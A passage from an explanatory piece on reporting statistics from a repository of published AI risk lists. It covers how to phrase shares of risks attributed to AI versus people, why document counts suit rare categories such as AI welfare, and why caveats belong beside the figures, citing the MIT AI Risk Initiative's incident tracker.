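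The word "present" matters because the coders followed each document's wording. The percentages also depend on the total used. As shares of all 1,725 entries, they would be about 36 percent for AI and 33 percent for people, with 14 percent uncoded.

A newspaper won't print all of that, but it could print a shorter version, such as "Published lists of AI risks attribute the risks to AI systems about as often as to people." This leaves out the four-point gap, which a moderate amount of coding error could erase. It is also consistent with the counts by document, since 69 of the 74 include at least one risk that comes from AI and 63 include at least one that comes from people.

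For a rare category, the number of documents is clearer than a percentage. "Two of 74 general frameworks list AI welfare as a risk" shows how little material the figure rests on, and the word "general" shows that the team left out specialist work. "Less than 1 percent of AI risks concern AI welfare" sounds like a measurement of the risks in the world rather than of what the documents list.

Warnings also work best next to the figures they apply to. On the page that explains the harm ratings in its incident tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that one incident can cause several types of harm, so the counts for different types overlap. It also notes that the lowest rating, Negligible, includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Without that note, someone could count every incident rated for property damage and include thousands with no reported damage. The Repository's download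 page could include a similar note that each row is an entry from a published list, that several rows may describe the same risk, and that the number of rows does not measure how likely or serious a risk is.
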